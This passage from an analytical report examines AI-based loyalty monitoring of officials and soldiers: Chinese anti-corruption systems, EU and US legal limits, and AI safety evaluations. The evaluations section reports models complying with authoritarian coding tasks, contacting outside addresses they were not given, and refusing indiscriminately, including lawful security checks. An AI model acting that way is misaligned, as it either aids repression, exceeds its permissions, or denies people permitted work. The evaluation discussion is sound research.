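Huang cites an earlier claim like the Hefei institute's. The Paper, a Chinese online newspaper, reported that a party school in Sichuan had developed a system called Smart Red Cloud by 2017. It monitored members' reactions to political education and was said to "calculate" their loyalty, but Huang reports no results. The party's study app, Xuexi Qiangguo, is simpler and much more widely used. It awards points for reading articles and answering questions, and records how long members spend watching clips of Xi Jinping, China's leader. Programmers soon wrote software that collected the points automatically,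 so a member with a high score may not have read the articles or answered the questions.

### Digital discipline inspection since 2025

The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) investigates party members for corruption and political offences. In January 2025, its annual meeting called for using big data against corruption, and since then the CCDI has given digital monitoring the national backing that Zero Trust lacked.

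Li Xi, head of the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, set out its plans in a work report on 12 January 2026, reprinted in *清风物语* (2026) from the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences. He wants inspectors to use algorithms to assess leads, help with interviews and review cases, and a big-data platform to closely track officials' use of power. He also calls for strict approval before anyone collects or searches the data. Inspectors opened 1.012 million cases in 2025, punished 983,000 people and detained 47,000. Li does not say how many of the cases began with an algorithm.

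The CCDI's showcase is the case of Feng Jiang, who worked for a local agency managing state-owned assets in Zhejiang province. He took bribes from bidders for public contracts and bribed members of the committees that chose the winners. Inspectors detained him in January 2025 after AI flagged several tenders, and a court sentenced him that November to two and a half years in prison. These details come from a Reuters story in The Standard, which cites the state broadcaster CCTV. Wang Rongfei, who works for the local inspectors, told CCTV that they had too many tenders to check each one. He said the software provided leads, which the inspectors then followed up themselves.

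Xiong's personal blog post, *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, gives more detail but no sources. One of the tenders was for a lighting project with 26 bidders. The winner scored far above the average without any obvious advantage in qualifications or technical ability, which suggested that someone had fixed the result. Xiong claims that similar systems across Zhejiang have produced 198,000 serious alerts, of which officials verified 73 per cent.

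That would mean about 145,000 correct alerts and 53,000 wrong ones, a far higher precision than insider-threat systems achieve when insiders are rare. The true precision may be lower, because "verified" could mean only that an irregularity existed, and some irregularities are clerical errors. But rigged tenders should be much easier to detect than disloyal officers, because every bid leaves documents, rigging may be fairly common, and inspectors can check an alert against payments and interview the losing bidders.

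Feng's case is weaker evidence of deterrence. Xiong quotes him as saying he had been "quite worried" because his actions would leave data, but he rigged the tenders anyway. A convicted man's statement publicised by the state is also unreliable evidence of what he was thinking.

Inspectors have reportedly used language models too. RSIS's *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, describes two uses of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In the city of Suihua, it helped to find old-age subsidies going to three people who had died. In the other case, it identified a bribery network that used 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a task that would have taken three months by hand. The commentary gives no source for either claim. Xiong also describes both cases, but puts the number of suspicious payments in Suihua at 11. The Suihua case is weak evidence of what AI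 adds, because comparing a list of payments with a list of deaths doesn't require a language model.

Data analysis also helps inspectors who already have a suspect because, as with plots among officers, the search is easier when they know where to start. A China Daily article by Yang (2026), *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, describes the case of Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC. Investigators compared decades of his work records with project documents and personal connections to find the partners and subordinates involved. He had put more than 83 per cent of his illegal gains abroad through associates.

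In February 2026 China's economic planning agency and seven other agencies issued guidelines for using AI in public tenders. According to The Standard, the software should flag irregular documents, supervise the committees that judge bids and pass clues about bid-rigging to the authorities. The guidelines concern how officials award contracts and do not mention their political opinions.

### The People's Liberation Army

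There is very little public evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses AI to judge its soldiers' loyalty. In its well-known human system, political officers share authority with commanders down to company level, and party committees make the important decisions. In 2016 Xi separated the army's discipline inspectors from its political department so that they could investigate more independently.

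The PLA also restricts phones and social media, mainly to protect secrets. In 2015 its newspaper, the PLA Daily, warned that smartwatches could record sensitive conversations or be used to track the wearer. The army also gives recruits computerised psychological tests, largely to screen for mental illness. An officer who checks a soldier's phone for classified photographs may also see his jokes about Xi Jinping, but such a check is very different from using software to score every soldier's loyalty.

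Chen mentions a closer example, a cloud system in Guizhou province that tracks every police officer's movements and reports them live. A commander could use it to see which officers had stayed away from a demonstration, but also to send the nearest patrol to a burglary. Chen doesn't say how the police use it.

The announcements about recent purges of senior officers didn't explain how investigators had found their evidence, so they don't show whether AI monitoring played a part. The party suspended Miao Hua, who ran the army's political work, in November 2024, and expelled him and eight other senior officers in October 2025. At least four of the nine had made their careers as political officers, who are responsible for the army's loyalty. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general.

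In July 2023 the PLA's equipment department publicly asked for tips about corruption in procurement going back to October 2017, which suggests that the PLA still depended on human sources. Software should find procurement fraud more easily than disloyalty, since fraud leaves traces in contracts and payments. But the PLA has good reasons to hide any loyalty-monitoring system, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that none exists.

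### How evidence of corruption can serve political control

The CCDI pursues corruption and disloyalty together. Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection* translates the communiqué of the CCDI's January 2026 meeting, which calls for a digital supervision system and for the removal of "two-faced people" who hide their real intentions. The communiqué doesn't describe the digital system as a way to find them. Li's work report gives priority to cases in which political and economic problems overlap. RSIS names three senior figures who faced charges of political disloyalty as well as corruption, including the former agriculture minister Tang Renjian.

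A ruler can use corruption evidence against officials he distrusts even if the software doesn't measure their loyalty. Let c be the share of officials who have taken bribes, and r the share of bribe-takers against whom the system finds usable evidence. If the officials he distrusts are as likely to have taken bribes as the rest, he will have evidence against a share c × r of them. The table shows the results for 200 distrusted officials.

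| Officials who have taken bribes | Usable cases if r = 20% | Usable cases if r = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| 50% | 20 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| 90% | 36 of 200 | 144 of 200 |

Better detection gives the ruler the most power where corruption is common. Where few officials take bribes, he would usually have to invent a charge, and more people would have to go along with it.

Suppose these 200 distrusted officials are part of a civil service of 10,000, half of whom have taken bribes, and the system finds evidence against 80 per cent of the bribe-takers. The ruler then has 4,000 files, but his courts can handle only 200 cases a year. If he prosecutes all 80 of the distrusted officials who have files and picks the other 120 defendants at random, a distrusted official with a file is certain to face trial, while anyone else with a file has about a 3 per cent chance. All 200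 convictions could be correct, so an observer would need to see the 3,800 unused files, not just the trials, to detect the bias.

Those unused files also give the ruler leverage over the officials they concern. Most of the officials whom Zero Trust caught kept their jobs, and some of them may have been subject to this leverage. Zhang told Chen that the system's purpose was to "save" officials at an early stage of corruption. A warning can do that, but it can also leave an official dependent on whoever decided not to prosecute him.

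### Whether these systems protect the public

Xiong argues that western critics misread these systems because they assume AI in China exists to control citizens. In his view, the Zhejiang software constrains the powerful on behalf of the public, because it issues a warning only when officials use their authority abnormally. This view has real support, since Feng's bribes corrupted public contracts and stolen subsidies leave less money for the people entitled to them. Xiong says the Zhejiang systems have recovered 1.409 billion yuan, and Li reports that inspectors returned 77.6 billion yuan to the public in 2025, though both figures lack independent confirmation. Local resistance to Zero Trust also suggests that at least some officials felt constrained.

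Chinese scholars are debating how to limit the systems. Yang quotes Yang Weidong, a law professor in Beijing, as saying that preventing the abuse of data is as critical as fighting corruption and that inspectors should comply strictly with the Personal Information Protection Law. Li's approval rules are another such limit. But the party decides whether its inspectors have followed these rules, and China has no independent court or press to contradict it.

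Research on who gets prosecuted gives some support to both readings, although it doesn't concern AI. Jiangnan Zhu and Dong Zhang studied leadership changes in Chinese provinces and found that competition between factions could increase corruption investigations of senior officials by up to 20 per cent. Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu concluded that Xi Jinping's campaign was mainly a sincere effort to reduce corruption, but that some people with close ties to him appeared to be exempt. The software could therefore catch corrupt officials and still spare Xi Jinping's allies.

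Xiong's case would be stronger if the systems also monitored the people who control them. The inspectors investigate their own colleagues, with 4,119 cases and 313 detentions in 2025, according to Li's report. But they work under the party's top leaders and are unlikely to investigate them unless Xi approves.

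## Legal limits on inferring emotions and political opinions

Unlike Chinese officials, employees in the European Union and the United States can take complaints about monitoring to courts and regulators their employer doesn't control. But European law is much stricter about software that reads faces and voices than about software that reads messages. In both the EU and the US, many protections are weak or missing for soldiers.

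### Faces, voices and keystrokes

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Article 5(1)(g) bans AI that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their political opinions, among other traits. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets the bans, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean.

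The Commission interprets the emotion ban broadly. The ban covers intentions as well as emotions, and an employer can't avoid it by calling an employee's anger an "attitude". It protects job applicants, contractors and people working online as well as staff in an office. Software may still record that someone smiled, as long as it doesn't infer that they are happy.

The exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, so an employer probably couldn't use it to justify searching for leakers. A company may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals if the stress creates a specific danger, but may not use the results to judge the person's work. A European company therefore couldn't lawfully test its staff's loyalty with a device like the one in Hefei, which combined data on facial expressions and brain waves.

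However, the European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, walk, heartbeat or way of typing. The ban doesn't cover analysing the sentiment of written text. A ministry may not infer that an official is angry from how he types, but the ban doesn't stop it from inferring this from what he writes. The Commission's reasons for the ban include the imbalance of power at work and doubts about whether emotion recognition works. In practice, the law forbids some of the least reliable methods of loyalty monitoring and leaves a more reliable one available.

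The ban also depends on where people are. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not prohibit all emotion recognition. This ban would stop police from scanning their own officers for angry faces at roll call, but not from scanning a crowd of demonstrators.

### Photographs and posts

The ban on inferring political opinions has the same gap. As an example of an illegal system, the European Commission describes one that infers social media users' politics from the photographs they upload, in order to send them political advertising. But the Commission's definition of biometric categorisation excludes social media activity, along with clothes and accessories. If the system used the captions instead of the faces, this ban would not apply. It also would not have applied to the experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which GPT-4o predicted people's party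 from what they wrote.

The ban also applies only to systems that categorise people individually, so it would not cover a single score for a whole regiment. Another exception allows law enforcement to categorise biometric data. The Commission's examples include sorting images by eye colour or scars to help identify victims of child abuse. An interior ministry that sorted its own police officers by their politics would struggle to use this exception, because law enforcement means dealing with crime, not managing staff.

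### The military and national security exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply at all to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)). The European Commission emphasises that this exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who operates it. A private contractor's system can therefore be excluded, while an army's system for assigning holiday dates might not be.

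The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state, which includes preventing activities that could seriously destabilise its constitutional or political structures. Scoring army officers for their risk of joining a coup could fairly easily fit that definition, but trying to find out who leaked a minister's expenses could not. Governments define their own security interests, but the Court has held that invoking national security is not enough to free them from EU law.

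Under recital 24 of the Act, a system sold to civilian employers falls outside the rules when an army uses it for military purposes. An army could therefore buy an ordinary insider-threat product and use it to look for plotters. If the interior ministry then borrowed the system for police work, the Act would apply to that use.

The exclusion may be broader than the Court will accept. Vogiatzoglou explains in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the Court has distinguished between what a state does entirely by itself and what it makes private companies do, which is still subject to EU law. On that reasoning, EU law would not restrict an army from analysing calls on its own network, but would apply if the army ordered phone companies to hand over its officers' private call records.

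### Fines, and duties that start in 2027

A company that breaks either ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99 of the Act. Each EU country decides whether and how far its ministries and other public bodies can be fined. The EU's own institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million, according to the law firm CMS.

Software used to evaluate workers from their messages is usually legal under the Act but "high-risk", which brings extra duties. Annex III includes in this category systems for deciding promotions and dismissals and for monitoring workers' performance and behaviour. Minor tools are exempt, but Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace* explains that the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. It is therefore unlikely to cover loyalty scores,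 which are profiles by almost any definition.

Employers that use high-risk AI systems must assign people to oversee them, keep logs, and tell workers before using the systems on them. This last duty would rule out secret scoring, but scoring that workers know about may deter disloyalty more.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for worker management. The duties will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly. A supplier that sells one copy before the deadline can therefore keep selling the same model to companies without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

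### The GDPR's rule on political opinions

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, generally forbids processing personal data that reveals someone's political opinions. It applies whether or not the data are biometric, so it covers much of the text analysis that rules on biometric data don't.

In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that reveals sensitive information only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that put officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations could name an official's partner, and so reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a case about Meta the following year, the Court added that the information doesn't have to be correct. A ministry that inferred an official's party from his jokes about football would therefore probably be processing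 data about political opinions, even if it guessed wrong.

Article 9 has exceptions, including explicit consent, opinions that a person has clearly made public, and laws that serve a substantial public interest. An employee's consent is rarely valid, because he may fear losing his job if he refuses. The exception for public opinions covers an official who campaigns for a party under his own name, but not political opinions inferred from his posts about football. The public-interest exception is the most useful to a government, because its parliament can pass a vetting law, though the law must be proportionate.

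The GDPR does not cover national security either, but the Court interprets this limit narrowly. In 2024 it ruled that the GDPR applied to an Austrian parliamentary committee investigating political influence over the country's domestic intelligence agency, since a connection with a security agency was not enough for an exemption.

Soldiers whom EU law doesn't protect can still rely on the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Smith and Grady v. the United Kingdom* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had violated the right to private life by investigating service members' sexual orientation and discharging them for it. The British government had argued that its ban on gay personnel protected the armed forces' fighting power. A soldier could make a similar complaint about an AI system that scored his politics, but he would first have to find out about the score.

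### American law

The United States has no general ban on inferring employees' emotions or politics. The closest rule for federal agencies is in the Privacy Act of 1974, which forbids them to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as freedom of speech. The Act allows such records if a statute expressly authorises them, the person agrees, or they fall within an authorised law enforcement activity. Even the CIA cannot exempt its files from this rule.

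Keeping a folder of an official's posts criticising the president would normally break the rule. A loyalty score is a harder case, because it is a guess about what he thinks and may not describe anything he said. The law enforcement exception is especially important for soldiers, because military law makes it a crime for a commissioned officer to use contemptuous words against the president. The army could therefore present a search for such words as a criminal investigation.

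Civil service law bars most agencies from punishing career employees for their party affiliation or coercing them into political activity. It also protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break the law, and such refusals are a check on leaders' power. But these rules don't cover soldiers or the main intelligence agencies. A regulation that took effect in March 2026 also lets the president move an estimated 50,000 policy-related posts into a category without most of these protections. Employees normally complain about violations to the Office of Special Counsel, whose head President Trump dismissed in February 2025.

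The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors, including voice-stress analysers and similar devices, on their staff. It exempts federal, state and local governments, so it doesn't restrict the Pentagon's polygraph programme. It is unclear whether software that judges honesty from written answers would count as a "device".

Some states go further. Massachusetts bans employers from using lie detectors even on people applying to join the police. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. New York requires private employers that monitor email to tell new staff. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting face scans or voiceprints, but exempts government agencies.

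### AI developers' terms and the Pentagon dispute

A government that rents a model also has to accept the developer's terms or negotiate different ones. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from inferring emotions in the workplace or profiling people by inferring sensitive attributes. These rules resemble the EU's bans, but they also cover text and apply to customers in other countries. Anthropic's policy has barred customers from scoring people's trustworthiness without notice or consent. Both companies' policies would prohibit most loyalty scores if applied in full, but Anthropic has allowed exceptions for selected government agencies.

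The limits of such terms became a public dispute in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

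A term on "mass domestic surveillance" probably would not stop a government from monitoring its own personnel. Clearance holders have agreed to vetting, and they use government computers that warn them to expect monitoring. Officials would therefore call this security, not surveillance, even though there are four million clearance holders and most of them live in the United States. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described a danger very different from a search of 10,000 officers' work messages. In his scenario, the government buys records of ordinary Americans' movements and browsing and uses AI to assemble them into a picture of each person's life.

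OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order, and published stronger wording a few days later after criticism. The new wording rules out intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons", even when it is not on a mass scale. Read literally, the term includes American soldiers. However, the wording refers to existing law, which already lets the military monitor its own networks, so the Pentagon could argue that nothing has changed.

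Even a clear term would be hard to enforce. A developer may not see what a customer does on a classified network, and its main remedy is to withdraw the model. The customer could then switch to a model with published weights.

### Three employers compared

Suppose a company, a ministry and an army each use a language model to score their staff's work messages for political disloyalty.

| Employer | European Union | United States |
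|---|---|---|
| Company | Not banned by the AI Act, with high-risk duties from December 2027. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids it unless an exception applies. | Few federal limits. Some states protect political activity or require notice. |
| Ministry | The same rules, unless the purpose is national security. Fines depend on the country. | The Privacy Act restricts the records, and civil service law restricts what the ministry can do with them. |
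| Army | The AI Act and the GDPR probably don't apply if the purpose is to prevent a coup. The human rights convention does. | The Privacy Act applies, but its law enforcement exception may be wide. Civil service protections don't cover officers. |

If all three switched to analysing faces or voices, the European company would break the AI Act, and so would the ministry unless it could show a national security purpose. The army's legal position would hardly change. In Europe, officers are therefore the least protected of the three groups, although a ruler has most to fear from their refusal to obey.

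A government can also change many of these rules. The Privacy Act allows any record that a statute expressly authorises, so a president with a compliant Congress could make loyalty files legal. The constitutional right to free speech would be harder to remove, but American courts have long allowed tighter limits on soldiers' speech than on civilians'.

### Enforcement so far

No regulator appears to have fined anyone under either of the AI Act's two bans. The closest precedents come from data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €700,000, for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The bank used the results partly to assess its staff.

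Austria's regulator fined the national postal service €18 million in 2019, and the company contested the decision. The postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's party preferences from demographic data, and sold the results for political advertising. This is probably the best evidence that European regulators will act against political inferences made without biometrics, though the case concerned members of the public, not employees.

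The largest of these penalties did concern employees. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million because managers in Nuremberg kept notes on their staff's illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and used them in decisions about people's jobs. The managers collected much of this through ordinary conversation. Staff found out only because a configuration error in October 2019 opened the files to the whole company for a few hours.

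American cases are fewer, and employees have won less from them. In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the Privacy Act's rule could apply to an agency's videotape of its employees meeting managers over a job dispute. Four years later the court denied the employees damages because the agency had not broken the law intentionally or wilfully. In Massachusetts, a job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews in which software analysed applicants' faces and voices, which he argued amounted to an illegal lie detector test. A judge let the case proceed in 2024, and the parties settled before any court ruled on his claim.

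## Assessing loyalty monitoring separately from mass surveillance

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about "mass domestic surveillance", a term that probably doesn't cover an army reading its own officers' messages. A single score for how much surveillance a government carries out would also miss this kind of monitoring. In a country with 20 million citizens and 20,000 officers, a ruler who started monitoring every officer would raise the share of citizens being watched by only 0.1 percentage points.

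Averaging a score for citizens with a score for officers would not fix this. Suppose protesters can bring down a ruler only if a large protest forms and the army then refuses to crush it. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 20 per cent chance that such a protest forms in a given year, and an assumed 50 per cent chance that the army then refuses.

| What the ruler has | Large protest forms | Army refuses | Ruler falls |
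|---|---|---|---|
| No effective monitoring | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Monitoring that halves both risks | 10% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Perfect surveillance of the public only | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Perfect loyalty monitoring only | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The last three rulers would have about the same average score. But the second could still fall to a protest, and the third to a coup by officers nobody was watching. The fourth would be safe from both, even though his citizens could meet and protest freely.

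### How the two targets differ

| | General population | Officials and soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Millions | Usually thousands to hundreds of thousands |
| Data the monitor already holds | Records scattered among companies and agencies | Personnel files, postings, work messages and issued phones |
| Base rate of plotters | Extremely low | Low, but often much higher than among citizens |
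| Training in concealment | Little, except among activists and criminals | Some learn secure communication as part of the job |
| Tolerance for wrongful punishment | Mistakes can number in the thousands and cause protests | Mistakes are fewer, but remove skilled people and alarm their armed colleagues |
| Check on power that is lost | Citizens' ability to organise and protest | The ability to refuse the ruler's orders |

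The first three differences make officers easier to monitor than citizens, but their training makes them harder to monitor, so a result from one group can't just be scaled to predict the result for the other. A detector that produces far too many false alarms among citizens might give a ruler a usable list of suspect officers, as in the earlier calculation. But a model that works well on people who post carelessly online might fail on an intelligence officer who has spent 20 years learning what not to write.

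### What a study of Chinese protests shows about soldiers

Some of the best evidence that AI helps an autocrat concerns surveillance of citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China. It compared news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, which included about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

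Local agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology look useless, because the places with the most of it would also have the most protests. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. They tested whether weather that favoured protest increased protests less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

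An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The reduction was about half where agencies had also bought high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, though, and in the researchers' simplest calculation its margin of error runs from almost no reduction to about a half.

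This is fairly good evidence that AI can reduce protest, but we can't infer much from it about whether AI can keep soldiers obedient. Facial recognition takes away a protester's anonymity in a crowd, whereas the army already knows an officer's face and where he works. The study also didn't measure refusals, desertions or leaks.

Beraja and colleagues also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is more relevant to the refusal check, because having fewer patrol officers means fewer people could refuse to confront a crowd. But it is only a small step towards replacing police officers, and it doesn't show that those who remained became more loyal.

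A similar study of soldiers would need records of when each regiment came under monitoring. It would also need an outside event that tends to cause desertion, such as a bank failure that delays some regiments' pay. If fewer soldiers deserted over late pay in monitored regiments than in unmonitored ones, monitoring would be a likely explanation. However, few armies would release those records, and a ruler would probably monitor his least reliable regiments first.

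### What existing evaluations measure

Several recent evaluations test whether AI models will help people gain or abuse power. None of the results below separately measures how well a model monitors officials or soldiers, or how readily it scores their loyalty to a leader.

*The Dictatorship Eval*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, is the closest test to one for loyalty monitoring. In March 2026, Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios, including requests to build systems for repression and to find a company's critics in its user data. Claude and ChatGPT resisted all the direct requests and Gemini resisted most, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. But all five almost always complied when Hall asked for a routine code change, even though the rest of the program made its authoritarian purpose obvious. Claude, for example, added logging to a system designed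 to give worse answers to a company's critics.

The coding result is probably more relevant to loyalty monitoring. A ministry would more likely have engineers build a scoring program than ask a chatbot which of its colonels are disloyal, and the engineers might ask a model only to fix an error in one file. Hall used other language models to grade the answers and had not yet checked a sample against human graders, so the exact percentages may change.

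Models may also refuse less often when a request targets a smaller group. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. The models refused 13.8 per cent of the time when the user wanted to take power from one person, compared with 41.3 per cent when the target was a whole society. If this pattern holds for loyalty scoring, a test that only covers entire populations would overstate how often models refuse to help against a few hundred officers. But the requests deliberately left out how the user would take power, so the results don't show how models respond to monitoring in particular.

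Other tests cover surveillance more directly. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. Some answers began with a refusal and then supplied detailed instructions, so a test that only counts refusals can be misleading. *SocialHarmBench* (2025) includes surveillance as one of seven areas, with examples such as infiltrating political groups with fake online personas. According to Hussain, *SocialHarmBench* leaves out any request that could plausibly be harmless. This makes answers easier to grade, but it would exclude many requests to vet staff, since most such requests have a lawful version.

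*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) examines whether an AI agent working inside an organisation will report people on its own initiative. In its workplace scenarios, some models reported the employer for conducting the surveillance. A few wrote to outside addresses the scenario had not given them, including one that appeared to belong to a state civil rights office. A ruler who used such a model could face leaks from the model itself. He might be able to prevent them by changing the model's standing instructions, since the same study found that optimised instructions turned nearly all the models into strong surveillance agents. *AuAu* (2026) similarly found that only two of 17 models resisted a simple instruction to behave in an authoritarian way.

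AI developers test for some related harms. The table of contents of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists evaluations of election integrity, political bias and influence campaigns. It has no heading for monitoring staff, though a broader category could include tests of it. The card also lists testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, as part of an assessment of the model's own behaviour. Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses his scenarios to train and evaluate its models, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". Anthropic added new election tests that run over several exchanges for the later Claude Opus 5.

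Developers also look for misuse after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists surveillance as one of seven kinds of harm and mentions customers who built systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Such reports can show that someone tried to use a model for repression, but not how well the system worked. They also can't cover a ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

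### Five proposed tests

The five tests below are proposals, although parts of some have precedents. Each covers a separate step, because a system could do well at one and fail at the next.

| Step | Measure | Comparison | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring attitudes | Precision and recall for people trying to hide their views | Human readers, and guesses from personnel-file facts alone | Participants risk a bonus, while officers may risk prison |
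| Detecting plots | Share of plots found in time, at a fixed rate of false alarms | Human analysts, and a simple rule that flags unusual contacts | People in a simulation may not plot as real officers would |
| Saving staff | Total staff hours needed to find the same number of cases | A human team with the same records | A short trial may not show how staff handle a permanent backlog |
| Deterring refusal | Share of groups that refuse together | Groups that face the same risk of punishment without AI monitoring | Players lose money among strangers, not their freedom among friends |
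| Obtaining a model's help | Share of requests that produce usable loyalty scores | The same request with a lawful or neutral purpose | The model may recognise the test, or a real user may hide the purpose |

To test how well a model can infer attitudes, researchers could ask volunteers in confidence what they think of a national leader, then have them exchange ordinary work messages for several weeks. The model would read the messages and guess each person's opinion. Half of the volunteers, chosen at random, would earn a bonus if it guessed wrong. The difference in accuracy between the two halves would show how much people can mislead the model by hiding their views. The researchers should also give the model each person's age, religion and home region, and measure how much more accurate it is with the messages than with those personnel-file details alone.

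The sample would have to be fairly large. If the model guessed correctly for 60 per cent of 200 people who were hiding their views, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,000 people. Volunteers who share their messages may also be less private than the average officer, which would make the model look better than it is.

To test whether monitoring can detect plots, researchers could hire people to play officers in a fictional army, give them duties that require them to talk, and secretly pay a few to organise a coup. The plotters would invent their own ways of hiding it, unlike the simulated employees in the CERT datasets, who follow a script. Many runs should include no plot, so that researchers can count false alarms.

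Researchers could include a plot in half the runs, even though plots are much rarer in real armies, because they can measure recall and the false alarm rate separately and then calculate the precision for any base rate. If software detected 70 per cent of the plots and raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other runs, 93 per cent of its alarms would be correct when half the runs contained a plot, but only 22 per cent when one run in 50 did. The researchers would still need many plots to measure recall precisely. If the software found 14 out of 20, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent.

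A test of staff savings should compare how long two teams take to find the same number of cases. If a human team finds eight of ten planted cases in 1,000 hours and a team with AI finds five in 200, the human team spends 125 hours per case and the team with AI spends 40. But the team with AI may have found the five easiest cases, which the human team might also have found quickly. Each team's total should include any hours that engineers spend maintaining the system and investigators spend on false alarms. Otherwise the test would repeat the mistake of counting the readers whom AI replaces but not the investigators who are added.

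Cason and Mui's laboratory game is a partial precedent for the fourth test. Its players could resist a leader who might read their messages. A new version could put players in groups of ten and reward each player for refusing an order if at least five refuse. In some groups, the organisers would fine one refuser in five, chosen by lot. In others, AI would read the players' messages and choose whom to fine, and the organisers would adjust the fines so that refusers still faced a one in five risk of being fined. If fewer of the AI groups refused together, the monitoring would have had an effect beyond the risk of punishment.

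Each player should also predict beforehand how many others will refuse. This would help separate fear of punishment from the belief that nobody else will join in. The test would be expensive because players in a group influence each other, so 300 players would provide only 30 independent results.

### Will a model score staff for loyalty to a leader?

The fifth test could give a model the same fictional personnel records with three different requests: rank officers by loyalty to the president, find signs that an officer was selling secrets, and summarise the officers' training needs. Researchers should check whether the model produces usable scores, not just whether it objects. They should also repeat the test with standing instructions from a fictional ministry, and with the requests split into small coding tasks.

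A high refusal rate alone would not show that a model can recognise abuse. Suppose one model refuses 90 per cent of requests to score loyalty to the president, but also 85 per cent of requests for lawful security checks. Another refuses 60 per cent of the loyalty requests and 5 per cent of the lawful ones. The first model looks safer if only the loyalty requests are counted, but it barely distinguishes them from lawful checks. A defence ministry that found it useless for lawful vetting would probably switch to a model with fewer limits.

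Models may be poor at judging whether an authority is legitimate. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. Such a model might refuse to help an officer avoid an illegal loyalty test while still helping the ministry run it.

People disagree about whether a model should make this judgement at all. Hall sets out the objection that a model can't determine whether a request comes from ordinary public administration or a repressive state, and that private companies shouldn't overrule elected governments. But a company that trains a model to comply with everything is also making a choice. Hall thinks models should at least be able to recognise what they are helping to build, and that laws and contracts should then determine how they respond.

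Public scenarios will also become less useful over time. If a developer trains a model on Hall's scenarios, a better score may only mean that the model recognises them. Free Systems therefore calls for new scenarios that stay secret until after the evaluation.

### Lawful screening and the dual-use problem

Democracies have good reasons to monitor their armed forces. In October 1982 Spain's intelligence service uncovered a plan by army officers to seize power the day before a general election, which the Socialists were expected to win. The authorities arrested three of the officers, and the election went ahead. Germany has vetted all new soldiers since 2017, partly to keep out extremists. Software that could find such plotters for an elected government could also find officers who were planning to resist a dictator.

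Four features help to separate the two uses.

| | Protecting constitutional government | Protecting a ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Object of loyalty | The constitution and lawful orders | A leader, family or party |
| Legal authority | A law that defines the threat and limits the data | The leader's order, or a law vague enough to cover criticism |
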